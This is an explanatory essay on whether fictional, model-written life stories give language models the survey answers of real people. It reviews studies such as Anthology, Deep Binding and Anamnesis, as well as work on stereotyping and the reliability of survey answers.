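# Whether a Fictional Life History Gives a Language Model the Values of a Real Person

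## What it would mean for a model's answers to be a person's values

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer survey questions in the voice of a person described in the prompt. Researchers use them this way to estimate opinion, to test a questionnaire before sending it out, and to explore the reactions of hard-to-recruit groups. One kind of description is a backstory, a first-person life narrative placed before the questions. If a model wrote the backstory, the life in it is fictional.

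*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) includes a life story that a model wrote in reply to the request "Tell me about yourself." The narrator is in their sixties and grew up in the backwoods with very little, sometimes going to school hungry. The day before payday, the mother would spend the narrator's whole allowance at the grocery store because she could not resist red roses at 29 cents a stem. The study's survey questions come from the American Trends Panel, a standing sample of US adults run by the Pew Research Center. One question is whether a decline in the share of Americans who belong to an organized religion is good or bad for society, with five options from "very good" to "very bad".

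Suppose the model, with the story in its prompt, picks "somewhat bad". The narrator is fictional, so no real person gave this answer. It might still be what one particular person with such a life would say. It might also be the typical view of older Americans from poor rural homes, or a leaning the model would have shown without any story. The evidence available for distinguishing these possibilities depends on where the description came from.

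### Ways of describing a person to a model

The shortest description is a demographic persona, which gives only attributes such as age, sex, education and party. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling a model to respond as a 35-year-old Hispanic woman. In silicon sampling, which Argyle and colleagues popularized in 2023, researchers have a model answer a survey as many described people and treat the answers as a sample.

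A backstory supplies far more text. Moon and colleagues had models write about 10,000 stories. A story may not mention the narrator's schooling or income, so the researchers asked the model each demographic question repeatedly, with the story in its prompt, and recorded how often it gave each answer. They then paired stories with real members of the Pew panel. The weight of a pairing is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the real person's attributes. If the model answers "65 or older" nine times in ten and "no college degree" eight times in ten, the story's pairing with a real 70-year-old without a degree has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Finally, the researchers added the real person's demographics to the story and asked the survey questions one after another, keeping the earlier answers in the prompt.

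The method is in use today. Anamnesis, an open web platform from Berkeley, offers 35,000 ready-made life stories and stores each narrator's demographics as probabilities. The stories have also grown longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model writes the life story as an interview of many turns, with automated checks on the output.

Real testimony can take the same form. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults for two-hour interviews with an AI voice interviewer, which produced transcripts averaging 6,491 words. The interviews followed the protocol of the American Voices Project, a US interview study whose questions also prompt the invented stories in Anamnesis. An invented life story can therefore cover much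 the same topics as a real person's account, even though nobody lived it.

A prompt can also include a real person's past answers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the prompt contains one real panel member's answers to every item of a questionnaire, word for word, and the model then fills in a different questionnaire. A model prompted with a real person's interview or earlier answers to predict that person's other answers is called a digital twin, and a stored collection of such simulations is called an agent bank.

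How much detail a prompt contains is separate from whether it describes a real person. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from a list of one European Social Survey participant's attributes, and compared the model's answers with that participant's own. These prompts contain much less detail than a life story, but the answers they produce can be checked against a real person's.

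The choice of model matters as well as the prompt. A base model only continues text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces the instruction-tuned model that most people use. Moon and colleagues argue for base models. They reason that the training text has hundreds of millions of authors, and that tuning pulls their many voices toward one that is helpful and largely unemotional. The tuned models they tried produced short, evasive life stories and opinions that skewed liberal. Park and colleagues, who had real transcripts and did not need a model to invent anyone, used an assistant model, Claude Opus 5.5. Preserving many voices matters most when the model has to supply the lives, so a model that is poor at inventing people may still be good at reading an interview.

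### What the surveys ask

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, may matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude concerns a specific action, object or situation. Schwartz's questionnaire for the European Social Survey measures ten values indirectly, through 21 short portraits of other people. One portrait, in the version that the research institute GESIS documents, describes someone who thinks tradition is important and tries to follow customs handed down by religion or family. Respondents rate how much this person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

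Most surveys are less strict, and Schwartz observes that survey researchers usually measure values with sets of attitude questions about religion, morality, politics or work. The World Values Survey, for instance, includes a question about whether cheating on taxes can ever be justified. The General Social Survey, a long-running US study, has items on redistribution, abortion, civil liberties and confidence in institutions. The Pew question about organized religion is also an attitude question. In practice, researchers who study simulated respondents count an answer to any of these items as a stated value.

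This looser usage has drawbacks, because several values may lie behind one opinion and answers to topical items shift with events. Schwartz cites a study of a four-item scale that sorts people into materialists and postmaterialists, in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people fell into each group. People may also report values they don't act on, although Schwartz lists voting, religious observance and choice of occupation among the behaviors that are associated with people's stated priorities. A model that reproduces someone's answers has reproduced what that person says about their values, but it may not predict their conduct.

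### Three claims about the answers

The statement that a model's answers are a person's values can mean at least three things:

- The population claim: over many simulated respondents, the answers to each question are distributed as they are in a real population.
- The person claim: the answers agree with those of one identifiable person.
- The profile claim: one simulated respondent's answers to all the questions, the answer profile, form a combination that some real person could have.

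In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) draws a related distinction for AI clones of personalities, between fidelity to a particular person and general likeness to a human being. Fidelity can be judged only against that person or data about them. A fictional persona can pass a test of general likeness, which needs no such reference.

No real person has lived an invented life, so there is nobody whose answers can be checked against the model's. Pairing the story with a Pew respondent does not solve this, because the respondent shares the narrator's probable demographics but has lived a different life. If the model's answers matched that respondent's, the added demographics could explain the match as well as the story could. Researchers using fictional backstories can therefore directly test only the population claim and the profile claim, by comparing the model's answers with a survey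 of real people.

Only real people's histories can provide evidence on whether a model's answers are a person's values, so any conclusion about fictional histories is an inference. If a model learned little about someone's values from their own two-hour interview, there would be little reason to think that an invented interview determines a definite set of values. If it learned a great deal, that would show that life stories can constrain the model's answers, but there would still be no person whose values the fictional narrator's answers could get right or wrong.

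### Four people and two questions

One of these claims can be entirely true while another is false, as a made-up example shows. Four people answer the Pew question about the decline of organized religion, from 1 (very good for society) to 5 (very bad). They also say how much they resemble the person in the tradition portrait, on a shortened scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). A model then answers both questions as each person. The last column shows the four people's own answers when an interviewer repeats the religion question two weeks later.

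| Person | Religion, real | Tradition, real | Religion, simulated | Tradition, simulated | Religion, real, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

On each question, the real group and the simulated group both contain one 1, one 2, one 4 and one 5. The usual measure of such a match is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is how far answers must move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is zero for both questions. If the model had answered 2 instead of 1 on religion as person C, one answer in four would have to move one step, and the distance would be 0.25 steps. Even random samples of real people don't match exactly. When Moon and colleagues repeatedly split Pew's respondents into random halves, the average distance between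 the halves was 0.057, 0.091 and 0.081 in the three surveys they used.

The person claim fails in the example. It is measured by the individual-level correlation, which is the correlation between simulated and real answers to one question across people. This correlation is zero for both religion and tradition, so the simulated answers don't help rank these four people. Even a high correlation would not have guaranteed agreement, because a model that placed everyone one step too high would still have a correlation of 1.

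The simulated people's profiles also don't match those of the real people. Real people who regret the decline of religion also care about tradition, and the correlation between answers to the two questions is 1. Among the simulated people it is −1. Simulated B thinks the decline is very bad but doesn't care about tradition at all, a combination that none of the four real people has. Someone in a survey of thousands might well answer that way, so testing the profile claim requires a large human sample and a measure of the distance between profiles.

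Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) supply such a measure in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They treat each profile of 100 answers as a point and find the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one. They then divide the 95th percentile of those distances by the same quantity computed among the real respondents. A ratio well above 1 means that some simulated people hold combinations of answers unusually far from any in the human sample. Running the comparison in the other direction shows whether some real people have no close simulated counterpart. Two separate human samples score about 1.00 both ways.

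They also show that the problem in the table is general. Shuffling the answers to each question separately among respondents who share the same demographics preserves every question's distribution but scatters each person's answers across many people. Predicting individuals well does not guarantee an accurate picture of the population either. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still understate the variance of the sample and overstate how strongly attitudes are correlated.

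### Why researchers ask people twice

In the table's last column, person C's answer changed from 4 to 5, and the other three people gave the same answers as before. Test-retest agreement is therefore 75 percent. The correlation between the two occasions is still 0.97, because C's answer moved only one step. In Park and colleagues' study, people's answers to the General Social Survey items matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 79.5 percent of the time. A simulation that missed a fifth of the first answers would have reproduced them about as well as the people themselves did.

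Survey theory expects this. Suchecki and Florès recall two accounts of it. In one, people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, and on another day they sample different ones. The other, classical test theory, writes an observed answer as X = T + E, a true score plus error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in answers that comes from stable differences between people:

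reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) applies the same ratio to simulated people, using each persona's average answer as T and the scatter of its repeated answers as E. T and E are harder to separate in real people. The paper's human panel answered twice, ten days apart, and some respondents may have changed their minds in between, which would make the measured figure understate how reliable their answers were.

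The noise is substantial. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines how far each person's answer lies from the average answer to the same question, using people who answered twice, a median of about four weeks apart. Stable differences made up 61.2 percent of the variance in those deviations, and noise made up the other 38.8 percent. Answers to items meant to measure the same value can also be inconsistent with each other. GESIS reports the consistency of the two or three portraits for each value as Cronbach's alpha, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Across 29 countries, alpha ranges from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement. The low figures are partly due to design, because each value has very few portraits, chosen to cover its breadth.

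A single human answer is thus an uncertain target. Under the formula, if the errors on two occasions are independent, the correlation between a person's two answers equals the reliability, and the correlation between the true score and one answer equals the square root of the reliability. Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76 on items with ordered options. On this model of error, a simulation that output everyone's true score would correlate at about 0.87 with their first answers, which is higher than the 0.76 for their own second answers. Retest agreement is therefore a benchmark and not a strict ceiling, so normalized accuracy, which is a simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest agreement, can exceed 1.

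## The case that an invented life story ties the model to one person

The view that an invented life story makes a model answer as one particular person comes mainly from a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, whose members include Suhong Moon, Minwoo Kang, David Chan and John Canny. They argue that a base model given a long enough story will continue in the voice of the person it describes. They tested the idea with two methods, Anthology (2024) and Deep Binding (2025), and extended it in several works in 2026.

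### Narrowing down the author

A survey question alone gives a base model little indication of who is answering, so its answer reflects a mixture of the many authors in its training text. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation, expresses this as a weighted average, which in simplified form is:

p(answer | text so far) = Σ p(answer | text so far, z) × p(z | text so far)

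Here z is the author's hidden state, including identity, beliefs and intentions, and the sum runs over all possible authors. The first factor is the probability that such an author would give the answer, and the second is the probability that such an author is the one speaking. A life story changes the second factor because some people are far more likely than others to have written it.

Suppose that half of all authors belong to group A, 80 percent of whom think the decline of organized religion is bad for society. The other half belong to group B, 20 percent of whom think so. Without a story, the model should answer "bad" half the time. If the prompt includes a childhood detail that A authors are four times as likely to write as B authors, the probability that an A author is speaking rises to 80 percent, and the share of "bad" answers rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. A second,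 independent detail of the same strength raises it to about 76 percent. More such details bring the share closer to 80 percent but never past it, because they don't distinguish one A author from another. To single out one person's answer, the story needs details that distinguish the A authors who think the decline is bad from those who don't.

Moon and colleagues at Berkeley argue that a long backstory narrowly constrains the narrator's characteristics, including personality and other traits that nobody asked about. The narrator who remembers the red roses gives an age and describes a poor childhood, but the choice of incidents and the style may also reflect the narrator's values. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* that unless a prompt fully specifies the speaker, the listener and the setting, the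 model samples from all the contexts that fit the text so far, and its answers vary accordingly.

Kang, following earlier work by Jacob Andreas, claims that a model of many people's writing comes to behave as if it tracked the speaker's state, not that it literally carries out this calculation. The formula also describes an idealized case in which training has converged and the training text is representative of what people write.

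There is some evidence that base models have learned a wide range of voices. Kang had models continue conversations from Reddit and two collections of chatbot logs, then compared the output with what the human participants had written. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 means that the two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. This result describes the whole mixture of voices and does not show that a story isolates one of them. The assumption that the text is representative is more doubtful. Of the narrators that models invented for Anthology, 42.5 percent were probably under 30, compared with 17.8 percent of adults in US Census figures.

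The group also has a psychological reason for using life stories. The psychologist Dan McAdams defines narrative identity as "the internalized and evolving story of the self" that a person constructs to make sense of their life. The story connects a remembered past with the present and an expected future. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* adopts a strong reading of this theory, in which the story constructs the self as well as explaining it. On that reading, a prompt with a life story supplies part of what makes someone a particular person, while a list of attributes only describes them.

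It is less certain that this theory applies to language models. McAdams's theory concerns a story that a person holds in mind and keeps revising, whereas a backstory is a fixed text. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their personas do not respond to current events unless someone updates the stories. The theory also does not imply that a few pages about childhood and work determine the narrator's opinion of genetically modified food, the subject of several questions in the group's tests. It offers a reason to prefer narratives to lists of attributes, but only experiments can show how much a narrative constrains a model's answers.

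### The Anthology procedure

In Anthology, a base model continues the prompt "Tell me about yourself" at a temperature of 1, which means it samples each word with the probability it assigns to that word. Moon and colleagues kept the prompt simple because complex or academic language produced more highly educated narrators. They considered using real autobiographies and oral histories, but the public collections were too small, and collecting new ones would have been expensive and raised privacy problems.

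They also argue that inventing a life and answering questions about it require the same ability. A model that can extend a half-finished story can also extend it with the narrator's reply to a survey question, so a model that is good at one task should be good at the other.

The researchers then pair the stories with real Pew respondents, using the weights that measure how well a narrator's probable demographics fit each respondent. They tried two ways of choosing the pairs:

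- Greedy matching gives each respondent the story with the highest weight, even if another respondent already has it.
- One-to-one matching uses each story at most once and maximizes the total weight.

Suppose respondent 1 has a weight of 0.72 with story X and 0.50 with story Y, and respondent 2 has weights of 0.60 and 0.10. Greedy matching gives story X to both. One-to-one matching gives Y to respondent 1 and X to respondent 2, because 0.50 + 0.60 is more than 0.72 + 0.10, so respondent 1 gets a poorer match. Greedy matching usually produced smaller distances from the human answers. Kang adds that greedy matching increases the variance of the survey estimates, since several respondents can share a story. One invented narrator can therefore represent several real people, with different demographics added each time.

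Each narrator then answers six to eight questions from one Pew survey. Before each question, the prompt includes an instruction for the model to keep its previous answers in mind.

### Anthology's results

Moon and colleagues compared backstories with two kinds of demographic persona: a short first-person biography that a program assembles from the respondent's attributes, and a list of demographic questions with the respondent's answers. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, using the better demographic persona for each model and survey, and greedy matching for the backstories.

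| Pew survey | Llama-3-70B, demographic persona | Llama-3-70B, backstory | Mixtral-8x22B, demographic persona | Mixtral-8x22B, backstory | Random halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and biomedical issues (Wave 34) | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Political typology (Wave 92) | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement (Wave 99) | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

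With Llama-3-70B, backstories reduced the distance by about 5, 10 and 3 percent across the three surveys. The distances were still 3.4 to 4 times those between random halves of the human sample. With Mixtral-8x22B, backstories helped on the food survey, but the demographic personas were closer to the human answers on the other two. Moon and colleagues write that Anthology outperformed the other methods on every metric with both models, but their figures contradict this.

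They also tried a variant in which the model receives a respondent's demographics first and writes a life story to fit them. With Mixtral, this variant gave the smallest distances on the food survey (0.236) and the AI survey (0.215). On the political survey, the short biography gave the smallest distance, 0.359, compared with 0.378 for this variant.

The abstract reports improvements of up to 18 percent in matching human answers and 27 percent in consistency. Both figures compare greedy matching with random matching, which attaches a respondent's demographics to a randomly chosen story, so they do not measure the advantage of backstories over demographic personas. On the food survey with Llama-3-70B, the distance was 0.270 with random matching and 0.227 with greedy matching, and the consistency measure fell from 1.362 to 1.070. These are reductions of 16 and 21 percent from the random-matching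 figures. The published percentages are higher because they divide the difference by the smaller, greedy-matching figure.

Adding a randomly matched story to correct demographics made the model's answers less accurate. The distance was 0.270 with the story and 0.238 without it. This is good evidence that the story influences the answers, because the two distances would have been the same if it had no effect. A well-matched story lowered the distance by 0.011 compared with no story, a much smaller change than the 0.032 increase from a randomly matched one.

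For the consistency measure, Moon and colleagues calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, once for real and once for simulated respondents. They then took the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of correlations, so lower scores mean a closer match. With Llama-3-70B and greedy matching, the life stories scored 1.070, 0.973 and 0.765, compared with 1.107, 1.032 and 0.767 for the best demographic persona. Random halves of the human sample scored 0.418, 0.411 and 0.327. These results have some bearing on the profile claim, but correlations describe a whole group and do not show whether each simulated respondent's combination of answers is plausible.

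Accuracy was also lower for older respondents. On the food survey, Llama-3-70B with backstories had a distance of 0.200 for respondents under 50 and 0.303 for those aged 65 and over. Older people narrate 7.7 percent of the Anthology stories but make up 22.7 percent of US adults. This shortage may have contributed to the gap, but it cannot fully explain it, because demographic personas were also less accurate for older people.

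Moon and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the absolute distances are mainly of historical interest. The design of the comparison is more relevant to what a backstory does.

### Deep Binding: longer stories and partisan perceptions

A model could do well on ordinary opinion questions by repeating what everyone knows about a group. Most Americans can guess how a typical Republican would answer a question about taxes. *Deep Binding* therefore distinguishes shallow binding, where the model answers as an outsider imagines a member of the group would, from deep binding, where it answers as a member would. Questions about how the two US parties see each other can distinguish shallow from deep binding, because insiders and outsiders are known to answer them differently.

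The method also changes the stories by having a base model answer a series of interview questions, with each answer added to the prompt for the next one. The resulting transcripts average about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 473 for Anthology. Longer texts contain more contradictions. For example, a narrator who was born and raised in California may later claim to have always lived in another state. Base models also drift into unrelated material, such as computer code or the credits for a hurdy-gurdy recording. A second, instruction-tuned model rejects such answers, and the base model tries again. The second model does not judge the narrators' opinions. With this automated check, the researchers produced about 40,000 stories.

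Some of the interview questions are close to survey questions. Kang reproduces a transcript in which the interviewer asks about political views, and the narrator expresses hatred of the government and contempt for both parties, then ranks past presidents. When the model later answers survey questions about politics as this narrator, part of the answer is already in the prompt. A good result may then show only that the model can apply stated opinions, rather than infer values from a life story.

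The researchers simulated three studies of partisans:

- In a Pew survey from 2022, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the difference between a party's ratings from its own members and from its opponents.
- A 2023 study by Braley and colleagues asked whether each party's members would undermine democracy, for example by ignoring the rulings of judges from the other side. The subversion gap measures how far people overestimate their opponents' willingness to do so.
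- A 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues asked people how they thought the other party rated each side. The meta-perception gap is the difference between these guesses and the actual ratings, which people guess to be more extreme than they are.

The next table gives the reported gaps for real partisans and for five base models with the long stories. The first figure in each cell is for Democrats and the second is for Republicans.

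| Respondents | Hostility gap | Subversion gap | Meta-perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real partisans | 1.630 / 1.606 | 0.445 / 0.398 | 1.091 / 1.182 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.016 / 1.072 | 0.379 / 0.278 | 0.423 / 1.323 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1.257 / 1.322 | 0.386 / 0.214 | 1.093 / 1.145 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.758 / 1.016 | 0.193 / 0.158 | 0.234 / 1.006 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.702 / 0.935 | 0.381 / 0.374 | 0.580 / 2.720 |
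| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.699 / 0.943 | 0.405 / 0.270 | 0.747 / 1.059 |

Every model reproduced the direction of all three effects. The hostility and subversion gaps were always smaller than the human ones, so the simulated partisans were milder than real ones. Mixtral-8x22B almost exactly matched the human meta-perception gap, but Qwen2-72B's gap for Republicans was more than twice the human one.

Demographic personas, which state the person's party, often did much worse. With Mistral-Small, their largest hostility gap was 0.444, less than half the gap with long stories. With Llama-3.1-70B, all three types of demographic persona had a negative meta-perception gap, meaning the simulated partisans expected kinder ratings from the other side than they received. With the long stories, the gap was positive, which is the correct sign. This is the best evidence in the study that a story adds something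 to a party label.

The long stories did not always outperform the other prompts. Across five models, two parties and three studies, they had the smallest Wasserstein distance in 25 of the paper's 30 comparisons. The five exceptions all concern Republicans, and the shorter Anthology stories had the smallest distance in each. With Qwen2-72B, demographic personas came close to the long stories on the subversion questions, with gaps of 0.361 and 0.365.

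The abstract reports an improvement of up to 87 percent in Wasserstein distance. The largest reduction for any one model and party in the three studies is 81 percent, from 0.163 to 0.031, measured against the weakest demographic persona. The strongest demographic persona had a distance of 0.061, so the long stories reduced the distance by about half compared with that persona.

The researchers also tested an earlier method by Park and colleagues on the invented stories. An instruction-tuned model, GPT-4o, first wrote expert reflections about the narrator and then predicted the answers. The method produced hostility gaps of 1.262 and 1.489, which were among the closest to the human figures. But its simulated partisans agreed with one another too much, so the gap divided by the spread of answers was more than 60 percent too large. Whether instruction tuning causes such failures is disputed.

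### Which features of the stories matter

To find out what produced the improvement, the researchers varied the stories while simulating the meta-perception study with Mistral-Small. Increasing the number of stories from about 2,500 to 41,000 reduced the distance from the human answers, mostly for Democrats. The distance also fell as the stories got longer, from interviews of one question to two, five and ten, which averaged 598, 887, 1,481 and 2,107 words. Using the critic reduced the distance by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans.

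A larger pool makes it easier to find a narrator with the right demographics, so we can infer little about individuals from that result. The effect of interview length fits the author-narrowing argument better, since more text should rule out more authors. But a longer interview may also contain more explicit opinions, and the experiment did not separate the effects of biography and opinion.

The critic's effect is the most relevant to the claim that a life story ties the model to one person. A transcript in which the narrator has two incompatible childhoods could have come from two different speakers, and on the group's theory it should leave the model with a mixture of the two. Removing contradictions should therefore help, and the critic did improve the results. But the critic also removes code, website text and comments by other speakers, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner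 prompts. All three experiments come from a single study and used a single model.

### What the 2026 work adds

Yu and colleagues ran a new test on the three Pew surveys with the Anamnesis platform, using long stories and a small base model, Llama-3.1-8B. With greedy matching, the distances between simulated and human answers were 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139, compared with 0.235, 0.346 and 0.180 for the best demographic personas. The reductions of 37, 37 and 23 percent are several times larger than in the original Anthology tests. The simulated answers were still 1.7 to 2.6 times as far from the human ones as random halves of the human sample are from each other.

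The order of the steps also differed. The narrators completed the surveys before the researchers paired them with Pew respondents. The answers apparently did not depend on adding a respondent's demographics to the story, so this is a cleaner test of the story itself.

Much of the improvement from Kang to Anamnesis must come from something other than the stories, perhaps the newer model or the randomized order of answer options. Kang reports a distance of 0.416 on the food survey for a similar model, Llama-3-8B, using the original stories and greedy matching, compared with 0.147 in Anamnesis. But the best demographic persona, which contains no story, also improved, from 0.432 in Kang to 0.235 in Anamnesis.

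Yu and colleagues also had simulated people choose the funnier of two captions for a *New Yorker* cartoon. Across 49 contests, the majority choice matched the real winner 59.2 percent of the time with backstories and 51.0 percent with demographic personas. With so few contests, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The average share of votes for the winning caption is a more sensitive measure. It was 59.8 percent with backstories and 52.0 percent with demographic personas, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

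Kang's dissertation extends the Deep Binding comparison to the food and AI surveys. With Mistral-Small, the long stories had distances of 0.112 on the food survey and 0.094 on the AI survey, compared with 0.188 and 0.183 for the best demographic persona. With Qwen2.5-72B, the distances were 0.047 and 0.019, compared with 0.078 and 0.076. The short Anthology stories had a distance of 0.083 on the food survey with Qwen2.5-72B, slightly worse than a simple list of demographic answers. Some of these distances are smaller than those between random halves of the human sample in the Anthology study, so the two sets of figures are probably not on the same scale.

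The 2026 study by Moon and colleagues tests decisions as well as opinions. In one experiment, simulated partisans play the Dictator Game, in which each player decides how to split money with a member of either party. Real players favor their own party. The researchers added repeated reminders of the narrator's identity and party to the long stories, along with an interview question that establishes the current year.

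These additions mattered. When the researchers simulated a 2014 study with the stories alone, Mistral-Small's Republicans gave an average of 4.01 to members of each party, whereas the real Republicans gave 0.65 more to fellow Republicans. With the date and the reminders, the simulated difference was 0.58. The pattern was the same in the Trust Game, in which a player sends money in the hope of getting some back. For a 2015 study, the average partisan difference was 0.04 with the stories alone and 0.94 with both additions, close to the human figure of 0.93. If a life story were enough to make the model act as a particular Republican, so many reminders of the narrator's party should not have been necessary.

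The researchers also recombined the instructions, years and participant pools of different studies. In the Dictator Game, switching to the later study's instructions increased the simulated partisan difference by 1.18, and changing the year increased it by 0.40. Switching participant pools changed it by only −0.02. Real people are also sensitive to wording, and no human experiment has tested most of these combinations. Still, the result shows that text outside the story can strongly affect what the narrator does.

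### What pairing by demographics can test

The group's survey and game experiments all match stories to real participants by demographics. Two 70-year-old women in the Pew panel might have identical demographic records but be assigned different stories. If the researchers swapped those stories, the model would receive the same two prompts and, apart from random variation, give the same answers. Every distribution, correlation and partisan gap would stay the same, so these measures cannot show whether a story suits the individual it stands for.

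The group describes its personas in different ways. Kang writes that a backstory binds the model to the persona of "a particular individual", but defines accuracy on surveys as agreement between two distributions of answers. Yu and colleagues treat each story as representing "a small, demographically mixed group of people", because it counts fractionally toward several ages, incomes and so on. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* warns against interpreting the personas as real people and states that the models do not have beliefs.

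The most defensible version of the view is that a long, consistent story gives the model one coherent fictional character to continue. The critic's effect offers some support for this. For that character to have definite values, two narrators with the same demographics but different lives would have to answer differently in stable ways that follow from their stories. Comparing group distributions does not isolate such differences or show whether one narrator would give the same answers twice.

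## The case that the model answers for a type of person

A model may answer for a type of person, saying what someone with the described attributes would usually say. On this view, a model given the description of a university-educated woman of 46 who manages people in a service company gives the answer typical of such women, and it gives the same answer for every woman who fits the description. Where real people share an invented narrator's age, schooling and outlook, researchers can compare the narrator's answer with those people's average answer, which is the conditional mean.

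The comparison becomes harder as the story gets longer, because fewer real people match it. Millions of Americans are over 65 and grew up poor, but very few of them also had a mother who spent their allowance on roses. If every detail counted, no one would belong to the type. Most tests of this view therefore use short descriptions.

### Groups as the target

Many users of silicon sampling want the model to answer for a type of person. Argyle and colleagues (2023) argued that a model's training text contains associations between ideas, attitudes and social settings, and that a suitable description can bring out those of one group. They called success at this "algorithmic fidelity". They gave GPT-3 the characteristics of respondents to US surveys, including the American National Election Studies, and compared the simulated attitudes with the real ones.

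In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Argyle and colleagues' simulation of the 2012 presidential election, in which the average probability of voting for Mitt Romney was 0.391, compared with 0.404 in the survey. This was impressive for a model that is now several generations old. Argyle and colleagues wanted the model to reproduce the patterns of the groups they described, so simulated voters did not have to match particular real ones.

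### Stereotyped answers

Critics see the same behavior as a defect. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that language models misrepresent identity groups and flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. A simulated group's average can also be wrong when the model answers as outsiders imagine the group, which the Berkeley researchers call shallow binding.

Ma and colleagues looked for both problems in models' answers about musical taste. They described each of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US survey of arts participation by seven characteristics, such as age, race, education and income. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer which of 17 genres each person liked.

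The models exaggerated some differences between groups and nearly erased others. Real women were 10.7 percentage points more likely than comparable men to like Broadway musicals, and the simulations added 45.3 points to that gap. For pop music, they added 32.8 points to a real gap of 8.3. Real women were also 5.4 points more likely to like country music, which does not fit the stereotype, and the simulations removed almost all of that difference. Income had little connection with taste among real respondents, but the simulated rich were much fonder of classical music and jazz than the simulated poor. Ma and colleagues compare this pattern to the class divisions of the mid-20th century.

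The simulated people were also too uniform. About 51 percent of the real respondents liked classic rock, compared with 95 to 99 percent of the simulated ones. A model that always gave the most likely answer for a type of person could produce this result, because it would turn a narrow majority into near unanimity. That explanation does not work for gospel, where the models were wrong about what is typical. Of the real respondents, 26 percent liked gospel, compared with 76 to 89 percent of the simulated ones.

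However, models do not always stereotype. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on a 68-item questionnaire about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. They changed one attribute at a time in otherwise identical descriptions and measured how far the answers moved on 12 scales. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial job moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Switching education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, although only 15 of the employees had no more than secondary education. Switching gender moved them by 0.06, and the real men and women did not reliably differ.

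On average, these models reproduced group differences at about the right size, but the models varied widely. The managerial switch moved one model's answers by 0.18 and another's by 0.98. The results may also differ from the music study's because there are more familiar gender stereotypes about musical genres than about workplace change.

### One simulation for each of 14,000 people

Suchecki and Florès could compare individuals as well as groups, because each of their 14,000 simulations had a real counterpart. They drew 500 people from each of the 28 countries in Round 11 of the European Social Survey. Each prompt listed 31 facts about one person: their country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and their answers to the 21 value portraits. Two instruction-tuned models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, had to work out from these circumstances and stated values how the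 person would answer 15 attitude questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion.

The researchers estimated the conditional mean with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise. They used it to predict people's real answers from the same 31 facts, and each person's prediction came from a regression fitted to other people. The table compares real and simulated answers, with both rows of variances scaled so that 1 is the total variance of real people's answers to a question.

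| Average over 15 questions | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the description explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance that it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the conditional mean | 0.436 | 0.586 | 0.549 |
| Correlation with the matched person | n/a | 0.279 | 0.259 |

The description explains 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the simulated answers as in the real ones, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. It was most extreme on the question of whether obedience is the most important value for children to learn, where the variance the description explained in the simulated answers was about 1.2 times the total variance in the real ones.

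Noise in people's answers makes them harder to predict, so it could account for part of the gap. Suchecki and Florès calculated that for noise to account for all of it with GPT-5-mini, more than three quarters of the variance in human answers to the median question would have to be noise. That is far more than the 38.8 percent that *Item-Mean Surrogates* found in a related measure.

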